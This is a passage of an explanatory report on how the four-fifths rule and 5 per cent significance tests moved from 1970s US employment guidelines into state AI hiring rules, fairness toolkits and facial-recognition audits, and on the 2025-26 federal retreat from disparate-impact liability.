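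Few employers in the 1970s made enough decisions for very small differences to be statistically significant. Now a large company can have a model score everyone who applies, and a vendor can pool results from many clients. With samples that large, a significant result can reflect the size of the sample as much as discrimination. Raghavan and Kim observe that with enough real-world data, a statistical test is likely to detect small, idiosyncratic biases that may not justify legal action.

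Not all such gaps are trivial, however. With a million applicants in each group, the employer in the last row of the table selects 20,000 fewer women than men. If there is no good justification for that difference, it does far more harm than a small firm could do with a ratio of 0.67. The z-test does not measure whether the gap matters, because it shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation.

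Selection rates also affect how easily the test detects a gap. Chance variation is greatest when about half of applicants succeed and shrinks as the rate approaches zero or 100 per cent. A five-point gap between rates of 55 and 50 per cent becomes significant with about 770 applicants in each group, but the same gap between 10 and 5 per cent needs only about 210.

The significance test is stricter than the four-fifths rule once each group has enough applicants for an impact ratio of exactly 0.80 to be statistically significant. The last column below gives the approximate number needed per group.

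| Highest group's selection rate | Other group's rate at a ratio of 0.80 | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 8,500 |
| 20% | 16% | 710 |
| 50% | 40% | 190 |
| 90% | 72% | 37 |

Below this number of applicants, the four-fifths rule catches gaps that the significance test misses; above it, the reverse is true. An employer who could choose its test would prefer the significance test for a small pool and the four-fifths rule for a large one.

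### When the two tests disagree

Two of the four possible combinations are easy to interpret. An employer that selects 50 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women passes both tests, and nobody would investigate on those figures alone. An employer that selects 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women fails both and should expect to justify its selection method.

The other two combinations are harder. If an employer selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio is well below four-fifths but the gap is not significant. Section 4D of the guidelines lets the agencies excuse a result like this if the numbers are small, without defining "small". The sensible response is to collect another year's figures. If the pool doubles to 200 men and 200 women at the same rates, z rises to 2.3, which is above 1.96, so the employer would fail the significance test it passed after one year.

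If an employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women, the gap is statistically significant but the ratio of the selection rates is 0.96. The agencies can still find adverse impact if the gap also has practical significance, which the guidelines don't define either. Scherer and colleagues report that courts have reached no consensus on what practical significance means or whether plaintiffs need to show it.

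In the same article, Scherer and colleagues suggest that the Supreme Court may have settled the question in Ricci, the New Haven firefighters' case, by describing a prima facie case as a significant statistical disparity "and nothing more". That is a lot to infer from the phrase, because the Court was contrasting a first showing with proof of a violation, not choosing between statistical and practical significance. They acknowledge that the remark may not be binding. If lower courts adopted their reading, a large employer could face a prima facie case over almost any difference between groups.

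### Many tests at once

Under a 5 per cent limit, an even-handed employer will fail about one test in twenty. That risk is tolerable for one test, but employers and auditors often run many. Suppose an even-handed employer compares men with women in fourteen different jobs, each with its own applicants. The probability of passing any one test is 0.95, so the probability of passing all fourteen is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 per cent, which leaves a 51 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. With a hundred jobs, a false alarm is almost certain.

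This figure is exact only if the fourteen tests are independent. Comparisons that share applicants, such as several racial groups each measured against the same white applicants, are not independent. The chance of a false alarm still rises as the auditor adds comparisons, but by a different amount.

A simple correction is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of tests. With fourteen tests, a gap counts only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 0.36 per cent of the time, which raises the limit for z from 1.96 to about 2.9. The overall risk of a false alarm falls back below 5 per cent, but real gaps become harder to detect. The employer with rates of 50 and 48 per cent and 10,000 applicants in each group has a z of 2.83. It fails if this is the only test but passes if the auditor runs thirteen others and applies the correction.

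Dividing the data can also hide a real gap. If the same employer reports separately on ten regions, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women in each, rates of 50 and 48 per cent give a z of 0.9 in every region. None of the ten gaps is significant, but the gap in the combined data is.

The period matters for the same reason. In the Fourth Circuit's *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), a prisoner challenging the selection of jurors asked the court to consider only the 1977 figures. The court found that one year was too small a sample to support even a marginal inference of discrimination, and considered the figures for 1971 to 1977 instead.

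### A face-recognition test with seven false matches

A non-significant result means only that chance could plausibly explain the gap, and a serious disparity might explain it equally well. If an employer's true selection rates are 30 per cent for men and 20 per cent for women, and 100 of each apply, the z-test will miss the difference more than six times in ten. Smaller samples miss it more often, so treating a non-significant result as proof of equal treatment gives firms a reason to test on as few people as possible.

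A British study of police facial recognition illustrates the difficulty. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested software from the Japanese company NEC for the police forces of London and South Wales. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) counted the system as "performing equitably" if it met any one of three criteria. One was that the variation between demographic groups was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, a limit chosen "following convention".

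In the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers walked past police cameras during five live deployments in London and Cardiff. Most were extras from acting agencies, and some were police cadets. NPL saved the video and later ran it against a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs. NPL made the list about twenty times larger than any the police had used so that it would produce enough errors for a meaningful comparison. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold, 0.60 by default.

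At a threshold of 0.64, the software did not falsely match any volunteers. At 0.62 it falsely matched one, and at 0.60 it falsely matched seven. At 0.58 and 0.56 it made more false matches, which affected significantly more Black volunteers than Asian or white ones. Mansfield concluded that the false-match rate was equitable at 0.60 and above and recommended that police use those settings where possible.

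Seven falsely matched people are too few to conclude much about equality. NPL's volunteers included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 170 white people. If four of the seven had been Black, Black volunteers would have been falsely matched at more than three times the rate of the others. But chance alone would put four or more Black people among the seven about 12 per cent of the time, so the difference would not have been significant and the system would still have met the criterion. This comparison would have reached the 5 per cent level only if at least five of the seven had been Black.

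The absence of false matches at 0.64 is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the software falsely matched 2.6 per cent of all Black people under the same test conditions, a sample of 111 would still contain no false matches about one time in twenty.

London's Metropolitan Police kept using the system and maintained that it had no statistically significant bias at 0.60 or higher. In August 2025 Professor Pete Fussey objected that the force was basing "decisive conclusions" on "just seven false matches" from a system that had scanned millions of faces, as reported in Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. He was right that the sample was too small. Mansfield estimated that, with a watchlist of 10,000, the software would falsely match about one passer-by in 6,000. At that rate, a million passers-by would produce about 170 false matches, which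 would be far more informative than seven.

Mansfield explained that running many tests at 5 per cent raises the risk of a false alarm, and disclosed that NPL had not corrected for it. A correction would have made a significant difference even harder to find, so its absence doesn't help explain why the study found none at 0.60. The recommendation to use a higher threshold was sensible because it reduces false matches for everyone, but a low number of errors doesn't show that they fall equally on each group.

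The finding also lost some of its meaning as others repeated it. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* describes settings with "no statistical significance between demographic performance". Significance is a property of a test result, but a reader could easily take that phrase to mean that the groups perform the same.

NPL has since tested other systems, and in October 2025 it reported on Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database with still images. DIGIT, a technology news site, gives the false-match rates as 0.04 per cent for white subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects. That is about one in 2,500 for white subjects and one in 18 for Black subjects, a difference so large that a significance test is hardly needed. The software would still pass a four-fifths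 test that compared the shares of people it did not falsely match, because 94.5 per cent divided by 99.96 per cent is 0.95.

In 2023, Mansfield at NPL concluded that NEC's software performed equitably in still-image searches, because it put the right person at the top of the list in every search and so showed no variation between groups. The test measured only correct matches, and the system that searched the national database came from another company, so the test could not have revealed the problem in that system.

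The Home Office has said that a replacement algorithm shows no statistically significant bias, and its *Summary* of the Cognitec test says the department has asked the police inspectorate to look into the matter. An NPL report of March 2026 found a similar result for another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* found no statistically significant demographic differences at two of the thresholds tested, 55 and 63. Neither statement shows how large a disparity could have gone undetected. To work that out, a reader would need the number of errors in each group.

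### Statisticians and judges on a fixed limit

Statisticians have long disagreed about how much weight a fixed limit deserves. In 2016 the American Statistical Association published a statement on p-values, the probabilities that tests like these produce. The association advised against basing scientific conclusions, or business and policy decisions, only on whether a p-value passes a specific threshold. It also warned that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect, or the probability that a hypothesis is true. In 2019 Ronald Wasserstein, Allen Schirm and Nicole Lazar argued in an editorial in one of the association's journals that researchers should stop using the phrase "statistically significant".

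Others thought abandoning the limit would do more harm than good. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis replied in 2019 that rules fixed before anyone sees the data make it harder for researchers to claim whatever result they prefer. A task force appointed by the association's president defended significance tests in 2021, if people apply and interpret them properly. Its members considered thresholds helpful when someone has to act, but said whoever sets one should consider the consequences of a wrong decision.

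The defenders have a good argument for fixing a limit in advance, and it applies to employers as much as to scientists, because a firm that can choose its limit after seeing the results will choose one it passes. But this is not a reason to prefer 5 per cent to any other figure. A false alarm meant some unnecessary work for Fisher's researcher, but for an employer it may mean an expensive validation study or a lawsuit, and a missed disparity may deny thousands of applicants a fair chance at a job. Nobody weighed these consequences when the 5 per cent convention passed from science into employment law.

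In the statistics chapter of the 2011 *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a reference work for US judges, David Kaye and David Freedman described 5 per cent as the most common significance level in social science. They cautioned that p-values depend on sample size, so a small effect can be statistically significant while a large one is not, and they encouraged courts to look at the size of the effect as well. Scherer and colleagues would go further for large data sets and replace the fixed limit with a flexible test of reasonableness. A judge could then excuse an employer with selection rates of 50 and 48 per cent, but the employer could not be sure of that when it chose its software.

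## How the two numbers entered AI law and software

American rules on hiring software rarely specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The EEOC applied the four-fifths rule to algorithms in guidance that it has since taken down. California and New Jersey refer to the 1978 guidelines but set no ratio of their own for automated tools. Computer scientists and software companies, who have no authority to make law, have made the firmest claims that 0.80 separates a fair model from an unfair one.

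### The EEOC's document on algorithms

The EEOC's *Select Issues*, published in May 2023, answers employers' questions about software that helps them choose staff. It starts from the Uniform Guidelines' definition of a "selection procedure", which covers any measure, or combination of measures, that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. Résumé scanners and games that give applicants a "job fit" score meet that definition, as written exams do. An employer can therefore check such software the same way, by comparing selection rates.

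In the agency's example, 80 white and 40 Black applicants take a personality test that an algorithm scores, and 48 of the white applicants and 12 of the Black applicants advance. The selection rates are 60 and 30 per cent, so the ratio is 0.50, and the difference counts as substantial under the four-fifths rule. This is an easy case because the gap is also about three standard deviations, so it would be statistically significant too.

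The EEOC called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" and warned that it might not accept a passing ratio as sufficient. It noted that smaller differences can indicate adverse impact when an employer uses a procedure to make many selections. Most companies buy screening software because they have many selections to make, so a passing ratio is least reassuring for the tools the document covered. The agency still thought the rule was a useful, "practical and easy-to-administer" way to draw a first inference and decide whether to look further.

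The EEOC therefore kept the rule as a trigger, along with some of its exceptions. The 1979 answers had not required employers to compare combinations of race and sex, but the EEOC went further by giving Asian women as an example of a group that a tool might disadvantage. Comparing smaller groups can reveal disparities that are not visible in broader counts, but it makes the ratio less reliable.

In 1978 the ratio's main purpose was to identify employers who had to validate their tests. The EEOC's 2023 document explained how to calculate the ratio but not how to validate a tool that failed. The agency said openly that its answers did not cover whether a tool validly measures anything important to the job. It did tell employers to consider job-relatedness and possible alternatives if a vendor expected a substantially lower selection rate for some group.

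The EEOC also told employers that they could be liable for a vendor's tool even if the vendor had wrongly assured them it was fair. It suggested that employers at least ask vendors whether they had checked for a substantially lower selection rate in any protected group. The rule of thumb treats a ratio below four-fifths as "substantially" lower, so vendors would naturally answer with an impact ratio. The advice was sensible, but it gave vendors another reason to produce a ratio above 0.80 and advertise it.

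The EEOC removed the document from its website after Andrea Lucas became acting chair, according to *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), a summary of the changes by the law firm Cooley. *EEOC Scrubs Info On LGBTQ Bias, AI, Diversity From Website* (Cullen, 2025) reported on 27 January 2025 that the agency had "recently pulled down" its material on AI discrimination. Employers lost an explanation of how the rule applied to software, but the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

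### California's rules on automated decisions

The four-fifths figure came from California, but the state's draft rules on hiring software defined "adverse impact" without a ratio. The California Civil Rights Council explained in its *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2024) that it had reviewed the Uniform Guidelines when drafting the definition. The guidelines define the term as a "substantially different rate of selection" that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. The council's draft covered every characteristic that state law protects, and it applied to practices that rank or prioritize applicants as well as those that screen them out.

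Adding ranking addressed a weakness in the four-fifths rule. Suppose a program ranks 100 men and 100 women and rejects nobody. Both selection rates are 100 per cent, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the recruiter reads only the first twenty résumés, and eighteen of them belong to men, the ranking has largely determined who gets an interview. An auditor could count the top twenty as "selected", but someone would have to choose that cutoff, and a different one, such as fifty, could change the ratio.

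The California Civil Rights Council later dropped the definition, and its *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) has only the word "Reserved" in its place. The regulations prohibit employers from using an automated system that discriminates on a protected basis. The provision on anti-bias testing makes evidence of such testing relevant to any claim or defence, but sets no pass mark. That evidence includes the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, the results, and the employer's response to them.

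Under this wording, an employer can't rely on a ratio alone. If its vendor reports a ratio of 0.85 from a three-year-old test on another company's applicants, a court can ask why the test was so old and whether those applicants resembled the employer's own. The final text is also tougher than the council's 2024 proposal on employers who do no testing. The proposal only let employers use testing to support their defence, while the adopted version also lets a plaintiff cite the lack of it.

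The four-fifths figure reaches California employers through a cross-reference. In *Final Text of Consideration Criminal History Employment Decisions* (2017), the state's general regulation on employee selection "herein adopts" the Uniform Guidelines, and in 2024 the California Civil Rights Council noted that its existing regulations still cited them. The figure originated in California, but the version the state adopted from the Guidelines lacks the significance test that originally accompanied it.

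The new regulations took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). California does not require hiring software to meet a particular impact ratio, but its employment regulations refer to federal guidelines that contain one.

### New Jersey's refusal to choose a number

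New Jersey's position is even easier to misread. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), in force since 15 December 2025, incorporates the Uniform Guidelines by reference in one sentence. It also applies them to every characteristic in the state's discrimination law, including age, disability and sexual orientation, whereas the federal four-fifths rule covers only race, sex and ethnic group. Someone who read only these provisions could reasonably conclude that four-fifths is binding law in New Jersey.

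When the state bar association asked whether the guidelines were mandatory, the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights replied that they offer non-binding guidance and "are not themselves a part of the rules". This is confusing, because the rules incorporate the guidelines. The division added that its rules prevail if the two conflict.

Under those rules, a practice has a disparate impact if it "actually or predictably" has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. The complainant must offer evidence, such as selection rates by sex, but the rules do not specify how far apart the rates must be. Business groups wanted the division to require a "significantly" disproportionate effect, and a parents' advocacy group asked it to define "disproportionately negative effect". The division declined both requests because, it said, any fixed standard could suggest "a categorical threshold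 below which discrimination is permitted". It also cited the Supreme Court's statement in *Watson* that no particular number of standard deviations decides whether a plaintiff has made out a prima facie case.

The division was similarly careful about vendors. Its draft included an example in which an employer would be liable for a vendor's biased algorithm "unless the employer took reasonable steps" to prevent the bias. The division deleted the example after the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey warned that employers might read it as a safe harbour. Employers must still take reasonable steps, but these are not a complete defence if the tool discriminates anyway.

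This approach prevents employers from treating 0.80 as permission for some discrimination, but it makes planning harder. Under the rules, an automated tool may have a disparate impact if the employer has not adequately tested it and shown that it does not adversely affect protected groups. The rules do not specify what result would be adequate. No tool will select every group at the same rate, so somebody has to decide which differences to ignore.

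Consultants and lawyers help employers make that decision. *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* (Boudjalis, 2026), written for a consultancy that advises employers on selection methods, recommends checking for "statistically significant differences" between groups. The advice is reasonable, but it brings back a test that the division had declined to write into the rules. A client who follows it will probably use the conventional 5 per cent level.

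The NJ Employment Law Firm Blog's post *What the Four-Fifths Rule Means in New Jersey Employment Discrimination Cases* illustrates the rule with an employer that hires 150 of 200 white applicants, 65 of 100 Hispanic applicants and 40 of 75 Black applicants. Four-fifths of the white rate of 75 per cent is 60 per cent, so the Black rate of 53 per cent falls below the threshold and the Hispanic rate of 65 per cent does not. The post correctly calls four-fifths a guideline, but a reader could easily conclude that the Hispanic applicants have no case. New Jersey's rules leave a tribunal free to decide whether the ten-point gap between the Hispanic and white rates is disproportionate.

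New Jersey also changed the final step of a disparate impact case. The division had proposed that a less discriminatory alternative must be "equally effective", but it removed those words, so an alternative may count even if it costs somewhat more or is somewhat less efficient. Boudjalis notes that this is a lower bar than employers generally face under Title VII. An employer whose tool has a disparate impact is therefore more likely to lose at the final step, so it has a stronger reason to avoid a prima facie case at the first step.

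### Feldman's formula

Computer scientists had already turned the rule of thumb into something much more definite. In 2015 Michael Feldman and four colleagues published *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, which defined the term mathematically. In their definition, which Watkins and colleagues reproduce, a data set has disparate impact if

Pr(C = YES | X = 0) / Pr(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

C is the decision, such as whether to hire someone. X is 1 for members of the majority group and 0 for everyone else. The top of the fraction is the share of the minority group who get a "yes", and the bottom is the share of the majority group who do.

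Feldman's formula looks like the four-fifths rule, but several details differ. For example, a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes under the federal agencies' 1979 answers but counts as disparate impact under the formula. This difference will rarely matter in practice.

The choice of comparison group matters more. The guidelines compare each group with whichever group has the highest selection rate, while the formula compares only two groups and always divides by the majority's rate. Suppose an employer selects 100 of 200 white applicants, 60 of 100 Asian applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants. If an analyst sets X to 1 for white applicants and 0 for all others, the selection rates are 50 and 45 per cent, so the ratio is 0.90 and the employer passes. The guidelines would instead compare the Black rate of 30 per cent with the Asian rate of 60 per cent, giving a ratio of 0.50 and revealing a severe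 disparity that combining the two groups had hidden.

The definition also treats a low ratio as disparate impact itself, whereas the federal agencies treated it as evidence that an employer could respond to. The formula has no term for sample size, so it treats a data set of twenty people the same as one of twenty million. It also applies beyond employment, because C can stand for any decision with a favourable outcome.

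Watkins and colleagues trace these changes one at a time and conclude that Feldman's definition no longer describes the regulation it was meant to generalize. They show that an analyst can easily restore the guidelines' comparison by dividing every group's rate by the highest group's rate and reporting the lowest result, which is 0.50 for the employer in the example. This does not restore the exceptions or the employer's chance to justify its practice, so they want computer scientists to stop calling any such ratio "disparate impact".

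The criticism of the name is persuasive, because naming the ratio after a legal violation encourages people to draw legal conclusions from it. A researcher comparing two algorithms needs a measure simple enough to calculate thousands of times, and no formula could include a judge's view of business necessity. The ratio would work just as well for that purpose under a plainer name, such as "selection rate ratio".

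### What the toolkits told developers

Many developers encountered the ratio through fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate measures of a model's bias. Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven of them in February 2022. Download figures were available only for the four open-source packages.

| Toolkit | Its name for the ratio | Suggested an 80 per cent threshold? | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
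| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | Selection rate ratio | No | 391,898 |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | Disparate impact ratio | Yes | 178,736 |
| Aequitas | Impact parity | Yes | 83,750 |
| Audit-AI (pymetrics) | 4/5 test | Yes | 21,159 |
| Salesforce Einstein | Disparate impact | Yes | – |
| Mortgage Fairness Monitor (Fairplay) | Adverse impact ratio | Yes | – |
| H2O.ai | Adverse impact ratio | Yes | – |

Watkins and colleagues warn that developers had downloaded the toolkits at least 600,000 times. That figure exaggerates the problem, because well over half of the downloads were of Fairlearn, the only product that suggested no threshold. The three open-source packages that did suggest one had about 284,000 downloads between them. Download counts are also weak evidence of how many people used the threshold or mistook it for the law.

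Some of the documentation encouraged that mistake. The hiring-software company pymetrics described a ratio above 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", although the EEOC had never required it. Audit-AI at least came from employment, but IBM used the same threshold in a tutorial on medical spending, where the Uniform Guidelines have no legal role.

The developers of Aequitas went further and applied the threshold to other measures. In their documentation, they treated any ratio between two groups' rates from 0.8 to 1.25 as fair, and cited the 80 per cent rule as support. (The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.8, so it doesn't matter which group's rate is divided by the other's.) One of those measures was the false positive rate, the share of people a model flags among those it should not flag. If a model wrongly flags 1 per cent of one group and 1.3 per cent of another, the ratio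 is 1.3 and the model fails. If it wrongly flags 40 per cent and 49 per cent, the ratio is about 1.23 and it passes, even though the error rates are far higher and the gap between them is thirty times as wide.

Developers were free to ignore these suggestions, many of which appeared only in tutorials and demonstrations, but someone new to the subject is likely to copy the tutorial. Microsoft left a threshold out of Fairlearn, but this did not always help. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked there for a recommended threshold, found none, consulted AI Fairness 360 instead, and ended up using 80 per cent.

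### Lending and insurance

Software companies also offered the ratio to lenders. Fairplay's product measured mortgage fairness by county and sorted the ratios into bands of below 80 per cent, 80 to 90 per cent, and above 90 per cent. Salesforce showed the four-fifths threshold in a demonstration of Einstein, which it also promoted with a customer story from finance. Yet Watkins and colleagues found no evidence that any field of law outside employment had adopted the rule.

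The ratio works poorly for lenders that approve most applicants because, as with unselective employers, a passing ratio can hide a wide gap in rejection rates. Fairplay's extra band improves on a simple pass or fail because it at least separates a lender with a ratio of 0.81 from one with 0.95.

H2O.ai, another software company, gave its customers inconsistent guidance on the 80 per cent threshold. A paper on its methods acknowledged that the threshold might not be relevant to measures other than the adverse impact ratio. But one of its blog posts introduced the four-fifths rule right after a sentence about discrimination in "hiring, housing, etc.", as if federal agencies applied the rule to all of them.

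New Jersey's rules cover landlords and lenders, but they refer to the Uniform Guidelines only in the part on employment. Lenders therefore face the same undefined standard of a "disproportionately negative effect" without a non-binding ratio to consult. The state's bankers asked for a safe harbour for creditors that comply with federal fair-lending laws, but the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights replied that it had no authority to create one.

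Insurers got more of what they wanted. They argued that the division had no power to regulate them, and it deleted the definitions that expressly mentioned insurance. But the division said the deletion neither extended nor limited the reach of the underlying discrimination law, so insurers still do not know exactly how far that law applies to them.

### A 2026 paper that repeats the error

Title VII contains no ratio, and courts have given more weight to statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule. Yet researchers were still presenting the rule as the law four years after Watkins and colleagues published their critique. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, calls the rule the "dominant legal test for adverse impact" in the United States and describes ratios of this kind as "the right target for compliance".

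Barach's main idea does not depend on this claim. A group ratio can show a disparity without identifying which applicants it harmed, so Barach's program tests each decision separately. It replaces an applicant's protected characteristics and closely related information with those of the advantaged group, rescores the application, and flags any decision that changes. An employer could use the results to decide which rejections a person should review. Barach also avoids one flaw in Feldman's formula by defining the advantaged group as the one with the higher rate of favourable outcomes, whether or not it is the majority.

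The paper also shows that the ratio is now applied to data that record no employers' decisions. One of Barach's two data sets consists of census records, and the program treats an income above $50,000 as if it were a decision to advance a job applicant. In those records, 10.9 per cent of women and 30.4 per cent of men have such an income, a ratio of 0.36. That is a large disparity in earnings, but no employer selected anyone, so a court would have no employment practice to examine. Barach nevertheless reports that correcting the flagged decisions improved the ratio without bringing it to "legal parity".

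Not everyone who builds auditing tools knows about the correction, though a single paper by an independent researcher can't show how common this reading is. A company that adopted a tool built on this reading might never see the exceptions in the original guidelines.

### Why people keep borrowing the numbers

The two numbers entered AI law and software partly because they were familiar. Employers have calculated selection rates since the 1970s, and consultants already know how to test for adverse impact and validate a selection method. A regulator that refers to the Uniform Guidelines can draw on that expertise without training anyone in a new method. A software company can sell a threshold that customers and their lawyers already recognize more easily than one it has invented.

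Officials often borrow from each other in this way. The California Civil Rights Council's first proposed definition of artificial intelligence followed one used by the EEOC, which had taken it from an act of Congress. Common definitions are convenient for companies that operate in several states, and drafters spend less time defending them. A borrowed threshold needs more scrutiny than a borrowed definition, because it may have suited its original purpose but not the new one.

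There is also no agreed replacement for the 0.80 threshold. The Supreme Court observed in 1988 that no consensus had developed around a mathematical standard, and New Jersey was still quoting that observation in 2025. Anyone who uses 0.80 can point to its age instead of justifying the number, but an agency that proposed 0.85 would have to explain why it had not chosen 0.84 or 0.90.

The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights has promised to apply the Uniform Guidelines in its enforcement actions "to the same extent" as the EEOC and other federal agencies do. How much the four-fifths rule counts in New Jersey may therefore depend on officials in Washington, who have already told the EEOC to give lower priority to cases based only on disparate impact.

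## What happens when the source of a number is withdrawn

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, in which he directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact cases lower priority. *Executive Order 14281*, a summary by the law firm Taft, quotes the order's aim of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A president can't repeal a statute, so Trump relied on his control over federal agencies. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), he revoked earlier presidential approvals of disparate-impact liability and ordered a review of pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that depended on it.

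The National Association of Scholars, an advocacy group that supports the executive order, predicted in *Trump Administration Ends Federal Disparate-Impact Theory Use* that the order would be very consequential if the government could carry it out in full. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objected in *Trump’s Executive Order* that agencies would have to drop pending cases and that the order also pushed them to ask courts to lift decrees and injunctions won in earlier cases.

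### From the order to the guidelines

In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that Congress has never written disparate impact into Title VI, so the department was only removing rules it had written itself. Title VII is harder to change because Congress added disparate impact to that title in 1991.

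EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the office in February 2026 whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as her agency interpreted them. On 9 June the office replied that they were not and named the Uniform Guidelines as part of the problem.

The federal personnel office, OPM (2026), then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026), and has little practical effect on private employers. Federal agencies must still use selection methods that are job-related and based on a sound analysis of the job.

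The EEOC's plans matter more to private employers. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026) explains that the agency split its withdrawal of the guidelines into two rules. One would rescind the interpretive parts, which presumably include the four-fifths rule. The other would end the duty to keep records of how a selection procedure affects each group. The EEOC listed the interpretive rule as ready for final publication without having published a proposal, and Seyfarth could not find the reason in the agency's announcement. The reason may be that interpretive rules don't normally require public comment.

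The EEOC expected to publish the interpretive rule in November 2026 and put it into effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the rescission to the White House for review. The agency apparently had not published a final rule by early December. It has said its withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, so the Labor and Justice Departments would have to act separately.

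In October the EEOC voted to rescind related guidance from 2012 on screening applicants with criminal histories, as Colvin reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

### The constitutional objection

The Office of Legal Counsel builds its case against the guidelines in five steps:

1. Nearly every way of choosing staff selects some protected group at a lower rate than another.
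2. If an employer can be liable for such a gap whatever its intentions, it has a strong reason to base decisions on race in order to shrink the gap.
3. A decision made for that reason is intentional discrimination against the people who lose by it, even if the employer's new policy never mentions race.
4. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race without an exceptionally strong justification, and it also forbids the government to push private employers into doing so.
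5. Lawyers should read a statute in a way that keeps it constitutional if the words allow. Title VII's disparate-impact provisions can therefore serve only to detect practices that probably reflect an intent to discriminate.

On this reading, a low impact ratio would rarely lead to liability. The plaintiff would have to prove that one specific practice caused the gap. The employer would then need only a rational business purpose, and the office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and high school diplomas are job-related. A plaintiff who proposed an alternative would have to prove that it worked equally well and cost no more.

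The office's main evidence that employers respond to this pressure is Ricci, in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' exam because it feared a suit. The case is good evidence that an initial statistical showing can influence an employer long before a court finds a violation. But the Supreme Court decided Ricci under Title VII and expressly left the constitutional question open. In its constitutional argument, the office draws heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence, which no other justice joined.

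The law professor Gail Heriot, whom the office cites repeatedly, had made a similar argument in a 2020 article whose title says that disparate-impact liability "Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal". The argument has some merit, although the four-fifths rule partly dealt with the problem by steering enforcement staff away from small gaps. The office's 25-page document attacks the guidelines' validation requirements and separate EEOC guidelines that encouraged affirmative action, but it never mentions the four-fifths rule.

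Its reasoning would nevertheless condemn much of what firms do to satisfy the rule, because it treats adjusting results to meet a ratio as the harm itself. Consider the employer that lowered its cut-off from 60 to 58 to raise women's impact ratio to 0.80. Someone worried about threshold gaming would object that no woman's chance of a job had improved. The office would object to the employer's motive, and would still object if the employer had gone on to hire many more women. (The opinion is mainly about race, but it cites an appeals court that extended Ricci to sex.)

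The objection is less convincing in the case of the employer that stopped giving credit for an unbroken work history, which predicted nothing about the job. Under the office's third step, removing that factor only to improve the ratio would seem to be discrimination against men, though an employer that removed it because it was useless would have done nothing wrong. Firms that accept this reasoning will be careful about what reasons their developers write down for such changes.

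### What the statute and the courts say

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and none of the three steps of proof in that text mentions intent. The Office of Legal Counsel doesn't dispute that Congress accepted disparate-impact liability, but it reads "business necessity" to mean something close to "helpful".

That reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. Duke Power lost even though it said its diploma and test requirements would improve the general quality of its workforce, which is a rational business purpose. The office answers that Duke Power's history of segregated jobs and the date it introduced the tests pointed to at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. This view of the facts is plausible, but the Supreme Court accepted the lower courts' finding that the company had not intended to discriminate and still ruled against it.

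The rule on alternatives has a similar problem. The office cites the 1989 decision that Congress partly reversed as its source for requiring an alternative to be equally effective, including on cost. In the 1991 Act, Congress told courts to apply the law on alternative practices as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. The passage the office cites does quote an older source, a 1988 opinion, but only four justices joined that part of the opinion.

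Employers also have a defence, so Title VII doesn't impose liability for a gap alone. The office would reply that the defence is too burdensome to be useful. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a statistical validation study, 19 for a study showing that a test samples the job, and 25 for a study of an underlying trait. This is a good argument for simpler validation rules, but a much weaker one for presuming that almost any test is valid.

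Federal agencies normally follow the office's opinions, but courts do not have to. Seyfarth notes that an agency cannot remove liability that Congress put in a statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue whatever the EEOC decides. Any rejected applicant could therefore sue an employer that stops checking its software because the government has lost interest.

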